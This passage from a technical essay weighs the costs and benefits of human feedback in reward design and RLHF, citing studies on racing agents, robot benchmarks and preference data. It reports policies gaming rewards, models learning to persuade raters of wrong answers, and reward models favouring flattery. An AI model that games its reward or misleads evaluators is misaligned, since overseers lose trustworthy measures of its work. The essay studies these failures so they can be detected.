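In November 2025, Ma and colleagues tested replacing the person with a model while keeping the rest of the search the same. They wanted an agent for the video game *Gran Turismo 7* that could compete with GT Sophy, a superhuman agent with a reward that experts had refined over time. The instruction was deliberately vague: "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship".

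Each search had four rounds:

1. GPT-4o writes ten reward functions from a list of the game's variables, planning each in plain English before coding it.
2. A filter keeps the five that agree best with preferences from earlier rounds.
3. The system trains a policy on each of the five for a fifth of the normal training time.
4. GPT-4.1 reads driving data and video frames from up to three minutes of each race, in 15-second clips, and describes how the two agents in a pair compare. A language model reads the descriptions and picks the better agent. After all ten pairs, a Bradley-Terry model ranks the five policies.
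5. One of the researchers watches the winner and writes a comment. The comment goes into the next prompt along with the winner's code and training statistics.

After the last round, the system trains a new policy at full length on the winning reward. In one variant, a model wrote the comments in step 5. Another variant followed Text2Reward and used human comments, but with only one reward function and one policy per round. The researchers ran each version ten times.

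The finished agents started last in four-lap races against 19 of the game's built-in drivers. An agent passed the sportsmanship test if it spent no more time in collisions or off the track than the worst of five trained copies of GT Sophy. Agents that failed this test counted as finishing last.

| | Human comments, five policies a round | Human comments, one policy a round | Model comments, five policies a round |
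|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that passed | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Runs that beat GT Sophy | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Best agent's average distance behind the leader | 243 m | 269 m | 320 m |

GT Sophy finished an average of 318 metres behind the leader, and a human player with over 25 years' experience of the series finished 549 metres behind.

If the source of the comments made no difference, a gap as large as ten passes against three would appear only about 0.3% of the time. Human comments therefore made the search much more reliable. The experiment doesn't show that human comments also made the best agents faster, because the difference between three wins over GT Sophy and one could easily be luck. It also doesn't show that training five policies per round helps more agents pass, because eight passes and ten are too close to tell apart.

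The model was much better at picking winners than at replacing the comments. Ten people who knew the game judged pairs of agents from the search. GPT-4.1 agreed with them 74% of the time, while they agreed with one another 79% of the time. If their mistakes were independent, the formulas used earlier for auditing a judge imply that the people were right about 88% of the time and the model about 82%. When the model had only video and no driving data, its agreement with people fell to 63%, which implies 67% accuracy. A team whose simulator records speed, position and contact should give that data to the judge.

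The wording of the prompts may explain part of the gap in passes. The prompt for the model's comments asked for an objective summary of the agent's driving and told the model not to say whether any behaviour was good or bad, while the researcher was free to say what needed fixing. The experiment therefore compares a person's criticism with a model's description. A model allowed to criticise might have done better, as might a 2026 model. The researcher also knew both the game and reinforcement learning, and a hired rater might not write such useful comments.

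### The price of a passing agent

A full-length training run takes ten days, so each shortened run should take about two. A search with five policies per round requires 20 shortened runs, or 40 processor-days, and training the final agent adds ten. At $2 an hour, 50 processor-days cost $2,400. This excludes the cost of the dozen or so PlayStation consoles that each run also uses.

The comments cost far less. A four-lap race lasts between 10 and 30 minutes. If watching and writing take 45 minutes per round, four rounds take three hours and cost $120 at $40 an hour, about 5% of the total. Even at the $120 an hour that some software engineers earn for such work, the comments would make up 13% of the total.

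Dividing the cost of a search by the share of runs that passed gives the expected cost of one passing agent:

| Search | Computing | Comments | Share that passed | Cost per passing agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human comments, five policies a round | $2,400 | $120 | 100% | $2,520 |
| Human comments, one policy a round | $860 | $120 | 80% | $1,230 |
| Model comments, five policies a round | $2,400 | $0 | 30% | $8,000 |

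Leaving out $120 of human work more than triples the cost of a passing agent. If passing is enough, the cheapest choice is to train one policy per round and have a person comment on it. For a team that needs to beat GT Sophy, there are too few wins to tell which search is better value for money.

The reviewer's availability matters more than their wage. With five processors and about 60 consoles, the search takes eight days and training the final agent takes another ten. If the reviewer takes two extra days to write one comment, the five processors sit idle, wasting $480 of computing, or four times what all the comments cost.

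### What makes a comment useful

In *PCGRLLM*, Baek, Kim and colleagues (2025) varied how specific the comments were. Their language model writes rewards for an agent that builds dungeon levels for a game. Each level has to fit a short story, such as one in which the player must meet a bat before picking up a key. The same model, given another prompt, comments on the finished levels, so no people took part in this test. Specific comments described faults in the levels, while generic ones gave broad advice, such as making minor changes to parameters, without referring to the levels.

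After six rounds, the average score on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.427 with specific comments, 0.398 with generic ones and 0.287 with none. This order is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. In the first round, before any comments could have an effect, the groups scored 0.009, 0.301 and 0.380, in the same order. Chance had therefore produced gaps of up to 0.37, more than ten times the final gap between specific and generic comments. The group with specific comments may have improved the most because it had the most room to improve.

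A comment is also less useful if the search builds on the wrong candidate. Baek and colleagues tried two search methods that select which earlier reward to revise. Adding feedback raised the results by 0.162 and 0.090 when a program scored the levels, but lowered them by 0.211 and 0.056 when the language model did the scoring. A team should therefore check that its ranking is sound before it pays anyone to comment on the top-ranked reward.

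A specific comment can correct a reward without anyone rewriting its code. *Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification* (Gajcin, McCarthy and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a car that changes lanes too often because its reward doesn't penalise lane changes. The user marks a stretch of driving with too many lane changes and names the feature that matters, the car's sideways position. The software then creates 10,000 variations that keep this feature and randomise the others. A network learns to recognise the unwanted behaviour from these examples, and its output becomes a penalty in the next round of training.

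This method needed an average of 123 marks to fix the driving reward, about four for a stock-ordering task, and three for a robot that turned on the spot instead of crossing a small grid. But a program made these marks in place of a user, and marking is only a small part of the work. The system presents ten recordings in each round, so over 50 rounds a person would have to watch 500 recordings to make three marks. At 20 seconds each, that would take nearly three hours. A budget for comments should include this viewing time.

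### An expert who tunes the weights

Many reward functions are weighted sums, and much of the search is for the right weights. In the *Gran Turismo* study, Ma and colleagues could make nearly all the generated rewards, including poor ones, correlate almost perfectly with the best one by changing only their weights. When they trained new agents on two of the poor rewards with the adjusted weights, performance improved, but one agent also had more collisions.

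A designer might therefore ask an expert to set the weights directly. Afonso, Leite and colleagues (2025), in *Self-correcting Reward Shaping via Language Models for Reinforcement Learning Agents in Games*, compared one human expert with OpenAI's o3 model on this job. The reward for a racing agent had four components: speed, leaving the road, position across the road and following the track. After each round, the expert and the model saw the same written summary of past weights and results, and neither saw any video. The table shows how often the agent completed a lap:

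| Weights set by | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 12% | 74% | 62% | 72% | 77% | 80% |
| Human expert | 0% | 14% | 66% | 87% | 94% | 26% |

The model was a better choice than the expert if there was time for only one revision. The expert was slightly ahead after the second revision and reached a higher peak, but lost most of the gain in the last round. The expert raised the penalty for leaving the road from 1 to 10, 20, 50 and finally 100. At 100, more than half of the attempts ran out of time.

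The results also varied widely between the five training runs behind each average. In the expert's last round, the standard deviation was 43 percentage points, so some runs probably still worked while others failed almost completely. Keeping the best reward so far, instead of the latest, would have protected the expert's result with no extra work. One expert and one track are too few to settle whether people or models tune weights better. The study also doesn't test how much it helps to watch a policy, which was the person's main job in *Gran Turismo*.

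### How far a search gets without people

The automatic alternative has improved since Eureka. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (October 2026) introduced BIRD, a benchmark that compares six published methods on 21 simulated robot tasks in four groups. Claude Opus 5 wrote the rewards for every method, and five of the six trained 40 policies per search.

REvolve did best in three of the four groups and came second in the fourth to RDA, a method in which a model rates images of each policy. None of the other methods was consistently better than the rest. REvolve was designed around human feedback, but BIRD's version has no raters and ranks candidates by whether the task succeeded or by the reward that comes with the environment. The result is therefore evidence for REvolve's way of searching, but it does not measure the value of its raters.

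It is also unclear which part of REvolve's search helps. The researchers tested 30 design choices by adding them to other methods on nine tasks. Keeping a larger population and dividing it into islands, the features that set REvolve apart from Eureka, showed no clear benefit on their own. Only four choices clearly helped:

- using the version of the policy from the point in training where it earned the most reward;
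- summarising the feedback for the language model;
- ranking candidates by task success;
- including the last four turns of the conversation in the prompt.

More detailed feedback, such as separate results for each reward component, did not clearly help. This fits the success of short written comments in *Gran Turismo*, although all the feedback in these tests was automatic.

The researchers then added five simple choices to RDA, including using the version of the policy that earned the most reward in training. The resulting method, ERA-U, does not use the benchmark score during the search, yet it ranked above every published method except REvolve. A designer considering paying for human review should compare it with a method like ERA-U. However, people who watched some high-scoring policies found their movements unnatural.

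Another BIRD experiment gave Eureka a budget of 16 candidates, split into anything from one round of 16 to 16 rounds of one. The split made little difference on seven of ten robot-arm tasks, but a single round did worst on the other three, which were harder. This suggests that a person who comments between rounds has little to add when the first batch already solves the task, so a team can run one round without a reviewer and bring in a reviewer only if the results fall short.

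### The computing bill

The cost of computing varies far more between searches than the cost of human review does. The table assumes $2 an hour for the A100 processors used in the first three searches and $3 for the newer H200s used in BIRD:

| Search | Policies trained | Processor-hours | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| REvolve, driving | 112 | 5,600 | $11,200 |
| REvolve, running or opening a door | 112 | 2,700 | $5,400 |
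| *Gran Turismo*, with one final agent | 21 | 1,200 | $2,400 |
| BIRD, humanoid robot | 40 | 24 | $70 |
| BIRD, care robot | 40 | 7 | $22 |

The language model adds little to these totals. Each of BIRD's searches used about 1.5 million tokens (pieces of text), which would cost about $15 at an assumed price of $10 per million.

REvolve's 1,400 comparisons would add 12% to 17% to the computing cost of its driving search. For BIRD's humanoid robot, the same number of comparisons would cost at least 20 times as much as the computing. The humanoid's simulator is so fast that it makes more sense to train extra candidates and ask people for a few comments than to have them rank every candidate. Four comments that take ten minutes each would cost about $40, including the vendor's margin.

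When each training run is expensive, a team can save money by rejecting bad rewards before training. *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes CARD, a system that tests each new reward on recordings of earlier policies. A good reward should give successful attempts more reward per step than failed ones. The comparison is per step because failed attempts often last longer and could otherwise collect more reward in total. If a reward fails the test, CARD skips the training and shows the language model what went wrong. In BIRD, CARD used about a tenth as much training as the other methods and performed worse, but by less than the difference in training would suggest.

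Such a test has to be hard enough to catch bad rewards. While developing ERA-U, the BIRD researchers checked whether each new reward gave an expert policy a higher score than a random policy. They dropped the check because it rejected none of about 600 candidates.

Preferences between trained policies make a harder test. The filter in the *Gran Turismo* study scores each new reward by

alignment = (preferences it agrees with − preferences it disagrees with) / all preferences

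A reward that agrees with 24 of 30 earlier preferences and disagrees with 6 scores (24 − 6) / 30, or 0.6. Ma and colleagues found that this score didn't predict which policies would win until they had about 100 preferences. Each search collected ten preferences per round, so even the last round had only 30, and filtering rewards by this score probably did little.

A team that runs several searches for similar tasks could pool the preferences it collects and pass 100 preferences during the third search. Old judgements remain useful because a new reward function can score old recordings, whereas a reward model in RLHF needs fresh comparisons as the policy changes. In the racing project, each bad candidate caught this way would save two processor-days, or $96, most of the cost of the comments for a whole search.

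## Testing whether the gain was worth the cost

In the *Gran Turismo* project, Ma and colleagues could see what human comments added because they also ran the same search with a model writing the comments instead of people. Most teams that buy human feedback don't have this comparison and need to set one up.

### Setting up a fair test

The team should name the cheaper alternative before any labels arrive. For a language model it is usually one of four: more demonstrations (example answers written by people), AI feedback, a ready-made reward model, or more computing, such as a larger policy. Beating a weak alternative proves little, so a team that can't tell which is strongest should try each on a small scale first. The test then has five steps:

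1. Give both options the same total budget, including checking, computing and staff time as well as labels. Train at several budget levels, because one option may stop improving early. If it does, the money it no longer needs counts as a saving.
2. Train each version at least three times from the same starting model.
3. Show people answers from the two policies side by side, in random order, on prompts that neither policy saw in training. These people should not have supplied any of the training data.
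4. Ask experts with more time to check a sample of the answers for correctness.
5. Divide the gain by the extra cost, and report the range of uncertainty along with the result.

Suppose that people judge 1,200 pairs, each from a different prompt, and prefer the policy trained on human feedback 53% of the time. That is three points better than even. The standard error from sampling is 100 × √(0.25 / 1,200), or 1.44 points. Training runs also differ by chance. If that variation has a standard deviation of one point and the team trained three copies of each version, then

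combined standard error = √(1.44² + 1²/3 + 1²/3) = 1.66 points

The 95% interval for the gain is therefore 3 ± 3.3 points. If the human feedback cost $120,000 more than the alternative, the estimated gain is 2.5 points per extra $100,000, but the true figure could be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 5.2. The 1,200 judgements cost only about $3,600 at $3 each, so a team that spends six figures on training data can easily afford a better test.

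New raters are necessary because a policy can learn the tastes of the people who trained it. Ouyang and colleagues measured this for InstructGPT by splitting their raters into five groups and training reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of raters in the training groups 72.4% of the time and those of raters in the remaining group 69.6% of the time.

New raters can be unreliable too. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often answer such questions without a settled opinion. When the researchers removed highly inconsistent raters, the majority judgment about harm changed for 18.6% of prompts. Evaluators can guard against this by showing each rater a few pairs twice, with the order swapped, and checking whether the result holds without the raters who contradict themselves.

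A team can also forecast the gain before it pays for training. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, start with items that several people have rated and that the reward model has scored. For small changes to the policy, they estimate

expected gain in human rating = A√d + Bd

Here d measures how far training moves the policy's outputs from where they started. A is √2 times the covariance between human ratings and reward scores, divided by the standard deviation of the scores. B is a correction that is negative when the gain starts to level off. If ratings have a standard deviation of one point and a correlation of 0.5 with the scores, A is 0.71. If B is −0.4 and d is 0.1, the expected gain is then 0.18 points.

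When the researchers trained a real policy and graded it with another reward model, the gain was only about half what the idealised calculation gave. The team in this example should therefore expect a gain of about 0.09 points, and can stop after rating a few hundred items if that wouldn't be worth the cost. The researchers tested the forecast only up to d = 0.1, so it can't show where heavier training would start to do harm.

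### What InstructGPT gained

The best-known evidence that human feedback is worth its cost comes from InstructGPT. Raters preferred answers from its smallest version, with 1.3 billion parameters, to answers from GPT-3, which has 175 billion. In their judgment, feedback improved the answers more than making the model over 100 times larger did. The smaller model is also far cheaper to run, which saves money on every answer.

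Ouyang and colleagues also compared the full-size InstructGPT with several cheaper ways to improve GPT-3:

| Alternative, all with 175 billion parameters | How often raters preferred InstructGPT |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 unchanged | 85% ± 3 |
| GPT-3 with worked examples in the prompt | 71% ± 4 |
| GPT-3 trained on FLAN, a collection of public language tasks | 78% ± 4 |
| GPT-3 trained on T0, another such collection | 79% ± 4 |
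| GPT-3 trained only on the project's demonstrations | 73% ± 2 |

The second row shows how much the choice of alternative matters. Two researchers spent an hour each looking for a good prompt, and the best one they found cut the rate at which raters preferred InstructGPT from 85% to 71%. The last row comes closest to isolating the value of comparisons, because both models learned from the same demonstrations. Raters who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as those who had.

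The budgets were not equal, however. InstructGPT had 33,000 rankings as well as the demonstrations, and nobody tested what the same money would have achieved if spent on more demonstrations. GPT-3 had also not been trained to follow instructions, so a team starting from a modern chatbot has much less to gain. People's preference for the smallest InstructGPT's answers did not prove that those answers were right. On one benchmark, it was slightly less truthful than a GPT-3 of the same size, although the larger versions were more truthful.

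### Demonstrations or comparisons

*Balancing the Budget* directly tests the effect of using more demonstrations, with more than 1,000 training runs on four tasks: summarising, giving helpful answers, following instructions and solving school mathematics problems. The budget ranged from 100 to 20,000 examples, and the share of demonstrations ranged from none to all.

Below about 1,000 examples, demonstrations alone worked best. With larger budgets, the best results usually came from spending most of the money on comparisons. On three of the tasks, 5,000 examples, a quarter of them demonstrations, did as well as 20,000 examples, three quarters of them demonstrations. At $0.67 per comparison and $0.75 per demonstration (the middle of the range the paper quotes), the first set would cost about $3,500 and the second about $14,600.

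Dropping demonstrations altogether hurt results, particularly in mathematics. The untrained model often answered in a word or a phrase, and comparisons alone did not teach it to show its work in the required format. Spending less than 10% of the budget on demonstrations first raised results on mathematics and similar tests by 15% to 20%.

The researchers then recalculated the results with the cost of a demonstration ranging from one-fifth to ten times that of a comparison. At most of these prices, it was still worthwhile to buy some demonstrations first and then mainly comparisons. The models all had fewer than ten billion parameters, and much of the data was synthetic, so a team should treat the split as a starting point. *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (2026) suggests that a team can refine it inexpensively on small models, since splits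 that were nearly optimal for small models stayed nearly optimal for larger ones. The exact split also mattered less as demonstrations became more expensive.

### Human and synthetic data at the same price

*Human or Synthetic?*, published in November 2026, comes closest to a full test of human feedback against AI feedback. For the synthetic data, a model with eight billion parameters wrote conversations that ended in two possible answers, and a larger model voted 32 times on which was better. Each example cost one or two cents, nearly all of it for the votes. The researchers priced human examples at $1.30 each, so $1,000 bought either 769 human examples or about 98,000 synthetic ones for the helpfulness task. They trained three models of seven or eight billion parameters on each kind of data and used a separate model to judge the results.

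Synthetic data was at least as good as human data at every budget up to $1,000. Most of its benefit came from the first few hundred dollars, and spending more could make a model worse. One model's win rate on helpfulness fell from 88% to 79% at $1,000, while the share of its replies that broke off mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. Results with human data improved more slowly but kept improving at larger budgets. At $13,000, the best human source overtook synthetic data on helpfulness for two of the three models, but it never caught up on summaries.

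Human data looks especially bad in the summarization results for Qwen-2.5-7B, which won 41% of its comparisons before any training. After training on 230 human examples it won only 20%, and it needed about 6,000 examples, costing $7,800, to get back to 41%. With 12,000 examples it reached 53%, still well below what it achieved with a few hundred dollars of synthetic data.

But the datasets differed in who wrote the answers as well as who judged them. Each model first learned to imitate the preferred answers in its dataset, so the result also depended on who wrote them. The human summarisation data dates from 2020, before modern chatbots, and imitating old summaries may have made Qwen worse even if people had ranked them perfectly. The comparison is fair for a buyer choosing between these datasets, but it doesn't show that people are worse judges than models.

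The human data sources also differed greatly. Preferences inferred from Reddit scores left all three models worse than before training, while the newer HelpSteer3 data, from raters who followed written guidelines, gave steadily better results as the budget grew. Models both labelled the synthetic data and judged the final answers, so shared preferences could have favoured the synthetic data. Two of the researchers checked 50 comparisons per task and agreed with the judging model about as often as with each other, which is reassuring, but the sample is too small to rule out such a bias.

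Splitting $13,000 between human and synthetic data didn't help. For Llama-3.1-8B on summaries, mixtures won 52% to 56% of comparisons, against 59% for human data alone and 72% for synthetic data alone. The human labels in these mixtures weren't aimed at the examples the model judge was likely to get wrong, so the result doesn't count against methods such as RLTHF, which send those examples to people.

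Human labels seem more worth their cost where strong models can't already reproduce people's preferences. *LLMAdBench* (2026) covers one such case, the placement of advertisements in a chatbot's answers. Before training, a judge with eight billion parameters was the least accurate tested. After training on human comparisons, it was significantly more accurate than much stronger models given only instructions. The gain was largest when the advertisements weren't labeled as advertisements, so the judge had to work out how they changed the experience of reading. This shows that a model can learn these preferences, but not yet that a chatbot trained with this judge would earn back the cost of the labels.

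### When the score rises and quality falls

Even a well-matched test can lead to the wrong conclusion if it measures the wrong thing, and the reward model's own score is the least trustworthy measure.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, studied this problem in creative writing. They trained a judge to reason about pairs of stories, then trained a policy using its judgments as the reward. A larger model, trained on readers' Reddit votes, rated the policy during training. The policy's rating reached 803, then fell to 501 by step 460. By the Elo formula given earlier, the policy at its peak would beat the policy at step 460 about 85% of the time.

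The judge's accuracy did not predict this. Training had raised its agreement with the larger model from 60.0% to 83.2% on a fixed set of story pairs. Yet at step 460, a policy trained with the original, less accurate judge had a rating of 542. Judges that answered without reasoning were also less accurate on the fixed pairs than judges that reasoned, but policies trained with them were rated higher in seven of eight matched settings.

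Developers can test whether the gain was worth the cost by saving versions of the policy throughout training and having new raters compare them, instead of looking only at the last one. Raychev and colleagues used a model as their reference, but it agreed with readers' votes only 79% of the time, so its ratings can't replace a human check.

Reward scores overstate the gain from training partly because of ordinary selection. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that training against a reward model behaves much like choosing among random draws using noisy preferences. Suppose a reward score has a correlation of 0.6 with true quality. The highest-scoring of 16 answers is expected to score 1.77 standard deviations above average, but its true quality will be only 1.06 above. With 100 answers, the figures are 2.51 and 1.50. Stronger selection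 therefore makes the score exaggerate the gain more, even before the policy finds any unusual flaw to exploit.

### Longer and more flattering answers

A policy can also learn human raters' biases. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that always choosing the longer answer matches 57.1% of the human choices in Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare chatbots, and 57.7% in another dataset, PRISM. Longer answers are sometimes better, so not all of this is bias. But a policy that learned only to write more might still win well over half of its comparisons, a larger gain than the three points in the example above.

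To check for this, a team can record the lengths of both answers in every comparison and fit

ln[p / (1 − p)] = a + b × difference in length

where p is the probability that the new policy wins. The constant a gives its win rate when the lengths are equal. Suppose the new policy wins 60% of the time and writes 100 words more on average, and that b is 0.2 per 100 words. The log-odds of winning fall from 0.41 to 0.21 once the lengths match, and the win rate falls to about 55%. Half of the apparent gain came from length.

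In *Human or Synthetic?*, the same check partly supports the result. On helpfulness, models trained on synthetic data averaged 82 tokens per answer, compared with 288 for models trained on HelpSteer3, so they did not win by writing more. On summarization, the synthetic-trained models also wrote less (92 tokens against 213), but the judge was instructed to put conciseness ahead of coverage, which may have widened their lead.

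Flattery is harder for human evaluators to catch than vagueness or jargon. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested reward models on pairs of answers that differed in one feature, such as jargon, vagueness or agreement with the user. The models scored vague and jargon-filled answers higher far more often than people preferred them, so human evaluation exposes those faults. But the models scored agreeable answers higher about as often as people preferred them, so human evaluation would reward flattery too. A better check for flattery is to ask the policy the same factual question twice, with the user stating opposite opinions, and see whether the answer changes.

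### Raters persuaded by wrong answers

On some hard tasks, raters approve answers because they sound right. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three minutes to judge an answer to a question about a long passage, and ten minutes to judge a computer program. The researchers already knew which answers were correct. After RLHF, people approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the outputs, but the share that was correct barely changed. With a reward model trained on general chatbot preferences, the share of wrong answers that people approved rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. About half of the answers were wrong, so out of every 100 answers, people approved roughly 35 wrong ones instead of 23.

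The cause may have been a faulty experiment. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the experiment's code cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the questions became unanswerable. The reward model was not given the passages at all, so it could reward an argument for being persuasive but not for being correct. When the researchers supplied the full passages and used a newer model, RLHF raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

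They repeated only one of the three experiments and did not rerun the human part, so the original result may still hold elsewhere. The dispute does establish that a policy learns to persuade when nothing in its training distinguishes correct answers from incorrect ones. A buyer can create the same conditions by giving raters too little time or withholding the documents they need. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) gives an everyday example. An invented citation looks as good as a real one until somebody looks it up, and raters are usually not asked to do that because it is expensive.

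The test compares how often people approve of the policy's answers with how often experts find them correct, before and after training. If approval rises but correctness does not, the policy has become more convincing but no more useful. Having experts spend 15 minutes on each of 200 answers takes 50 hours, which costs about $3,000 at $40 an hour plus the vendor's margin. Specialist subjects would cost more.

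### A break-even calculation

Once a team trusts its measured gain, it can put a value on it:

net value = gain in points × value of a point per month × months of use − extra cost

In a hypothetical case, 20,000 comparisons cost $72,000, and staff, testing and computing add $48,000 beyond what AI feedback would have needed, for the total extra cost of $120,000 used earlier. The feedback improves the model by three points, each worth $8,000 a month to the product, and the team expects to replace the model after six months. The gain is therefore worth $144,000, which is $24,000 more than the extra cost. The feedback would break even after five months with a three-point gain, or after six months with a gain of 2.5 points.

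The next table changes one input at a time:

| Input | Range | Net value at each end |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the comparisons | 20% lower to 20% higher | $38,000 to $10,000 |
| Value of a point per month | $5,000 to $12,000 | −$30,000 to $96,000 |
| Months of use | 3 to 9 | −$48,000 to $96,000 |
| Gain over AI feedback | −0.3 to 6.3 points | −$134,000 to $182,000 |

Negotiating a lower price doesn't change the conclusion, but changing any of the other inputs can. The gain matters most, and it is also the one the team can measure more precisely. Collecting four times as many evaluation judgements, for another $10,800, and doing six training runs of each version instead of three would narrow the interval to about 3 ± 1.8 points, which would still include the break-even point of 2.5. When the estimated gain is this close to break-even, no reasonable amount of testing would establish whether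 the purchase is worthwhile, and the team would have to accept some risk of a loss.

The period of use is easy to overestimate. It ends when the team replaces the model, or earlier if a new base model performs as well without the feedback. The advantage may also fade gradually. If it starts at three points and shrinks by 15% each month, six months of use are worth about $100,000 instead of $144,000, and the project loses $20,000. But if the comparisons also help train the next model, they remain valuable after the first is replaced.

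The number of users can matter more than all of this, because it changes the value of a point without changing the cost of the labels. A product with a tenth of the usage might gain only $800 a month from each point and take 50 months to recover the $120,000. One with ten times the usage would recover it in about two weeks. The same dataset can therefore be worth its cost to a large company but not to a small one.

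### Before the next order

Many purchases probably fail this test. Lambert calls the millions of dollars probably lost on unused preference data "just the cost of doing business", and he doubts that many organisations have the expertise to make full use of what they buy. A team's decision to reorder should depend only on what the next batch would add, not on money already spent.

In *AI 数据公司凶猛*, a report on the data industry, 黄小艺 and 王兆洋 (2026) write that model developers now calculate the return on the data they buy and run ablations, in which they train the same model with and without a dataset and compare the results. Some have blacklisted suppliers after finding their data in disorder. The report puts the price of a single record of a user's actions at 1,000 to 3,000 yuan, so 10,000 records cost 10 to 30 million yuan. Testing 500 records first would put at most 1.5 million yuan at risk.

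A faulty benchmark can also make good data look useless in an ablation. The same report notes that OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a well-known programming benchmark, and that 59.4% of the 138 problems audited had substantial faults. Before dropping a data supplier because an ablation shows no gain, a team should work through a few dozen of its own test questions by hand.

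## What human feedback reveals beyond a higher score

The break-even calculation credits human feedback only with improving the policy and leaves out any insight the designer gains. Teams can easily claim insight without checking it, so the claim needs a definition that it can fail. A finding about the task, the raters or the reward counts as an insight if:

- the designer did not already know it;
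- the scores the team was tracking did not show it;
- it changes a later decision.

Feedback reveals more than a score when it tells designers something that they didn't already know and that could change a decision. The bad camera angle that people spotted in the experiments for *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* qualifies. Learning that people like polite answers does not, because every designer already knows it. A 53% win rate may change a decision, but it is a score. An odd gait doesn't qualify if nobody plans to correct it, because noticing it changes no decision.

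### Faults that a high score hides

The same project included a small study of whether high-scoring robots behave as people would want. Two of the researchers rated 257 clips of trained policies on 22 simulated tasks, without seeing which method had produced each clip. They used five-point scales for completion (how fully the policy did the task) and naturalness (how closely it did the task in the way they expected).

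Of 67 policies trained to make a humanoid robot walk and crawl, nine earned more than 75% of the reference reward, which comes with the test environment. Raters judged all nine unnatural, and some flailed wildly as they moved. To find out whether training or the reward was to blame, the researchers wrote two simple policies by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place. These earned about as much as the trained policies, so the problem was the reward. It is based on posture, speed and low effort, and a robot can score well on all three without taking a normal step.

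In a similar example, a policy for scratching a patient's itch also earned at least 75% of the reference reward, yet at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with over 3 kN of force, roughly the weight of 300 kg. People did not find this problem by watching, and contact force is hard to see in a video. The researchers report the force alongside the policy's poor result on another reward, which the care-robot benchmark Assistax supplies to represent patients' preferences.

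The table compares the raters' completion ratings with the benchmark scores, both on a scale from 0 to 1. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the ratings and the scores put the clips in the same order.

| Tasks | Clips | Average benchmark score | Average human rating | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm (Meta-World) | 79 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Simple moving robots (MuJoCo) | 41 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
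| Care robot (Assistax) | 70 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| Humanoid (HumanoidBench) | 67 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

Human ratings and benchmark scores disagreed for both the humanoid and the care robot. The humanoid's reward was too high, while people rated the care robot too highly because its arm seemed to be in the right place and the camera was too far away to show whether the tool was touching the patient. Designers can therefore use such disagreements to decide what to investigate, but not to tell whether the ratings or the scores are wrong. Reviewers of a care robot should see the force readings as well as the video.

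The study had only two raters, both of whom knew its purpose, and they often disagreed about naturalness. On the 17 clips that both rated for naturalness, their ratings had a rank correlation of only 0.54, compared with 0.83 for completion. The finding that the humanoid looked unnatural is more reliable than this suggests, because 70 of its 73 naturalness ratings were the lowest possible and the raters marked all 73 as high-confidence. For the robot arm and the care robot, they were highly confident only about half the time.

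Human review seems to add most once policies score well. On low-scoring clips, ratings from the model judge, Claude Opus 5, were about as close to the benchmark as people's ratings. On high-scoring clips, its ratings were off by 0.42 on average, compared with about 0.23 for people. Relying on such a judge in a search will therefore make it hard to tell a good policy from a very good one.

The humanoid result meets the first two conditions for an insight, at least for anyone who had trusted the benchmark. The researchers conclude that naturalness needs to be part of the objective or the feedback, but they did not rewrite the reward and train again, so the result does not yet meet the third condition.

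### What raters reward

A rater's choice between two answers does not come with a reason, but a large set of choices may show a pattern. *Inverse Constitutional AI* looks for one by having a language model read each pair of answers and the rater's choice, then propose principles that might explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". Software groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. The model then uses each remaining principle to predict the choices in all the pairs, and the method keeps the principles with the most correct predictions after subtracting the wrong ones.

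To check that the principles described the data and not the model's own preferences, the researchers reversed all the labels in a dataset, so that the worse answer counted as the better one. They then extracted principles from 65 of the reversed comparisons. On new pairs, GPT-4o's choices matched the reversed labels 66% of the time with the principles and 27% without them.

The method also found preferences that few designers would ask for. When only one of two answers used a numbered list, people chose it 73% of the time in the AlpacaEval dataset and 62% of the time in Chatbot Arena. Answers that put neutrality ahead of information won 58% of the time in PRISM but only 41% in Chatbot Arena, so a team that mixes these two datasets is training its reward model on conflicting preferences.

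In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) turn each of the two answers in a comparison into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then subtract one list from the other. A small network called a sparse autoencoder describes the difference using about four of 32 possible features. A language model reads examples of each feature and names it, and a regression estimates how much each feature affects raters' choices when the answers are equally long.

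The most useful finding is that Chatbot Arena users strongly dislike refusals. A response's predicted win rate is 31 percentage points lower when it refuses than when its rival does, so a refusal wins about 35% of the time against a response that doesn't refuse. Many of these refusals were correct, and the answer that won was often unsafe.

The researchers reversed the labels on up to 1,000 of the pairs that showed this pattern most strongly and trained a new reward model. On a safety test where random guessing scores 25%, accuracy rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, with no significant loss on other tests. Reversing the labels also changed the site's ranking of chatbots: 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 Elo points.

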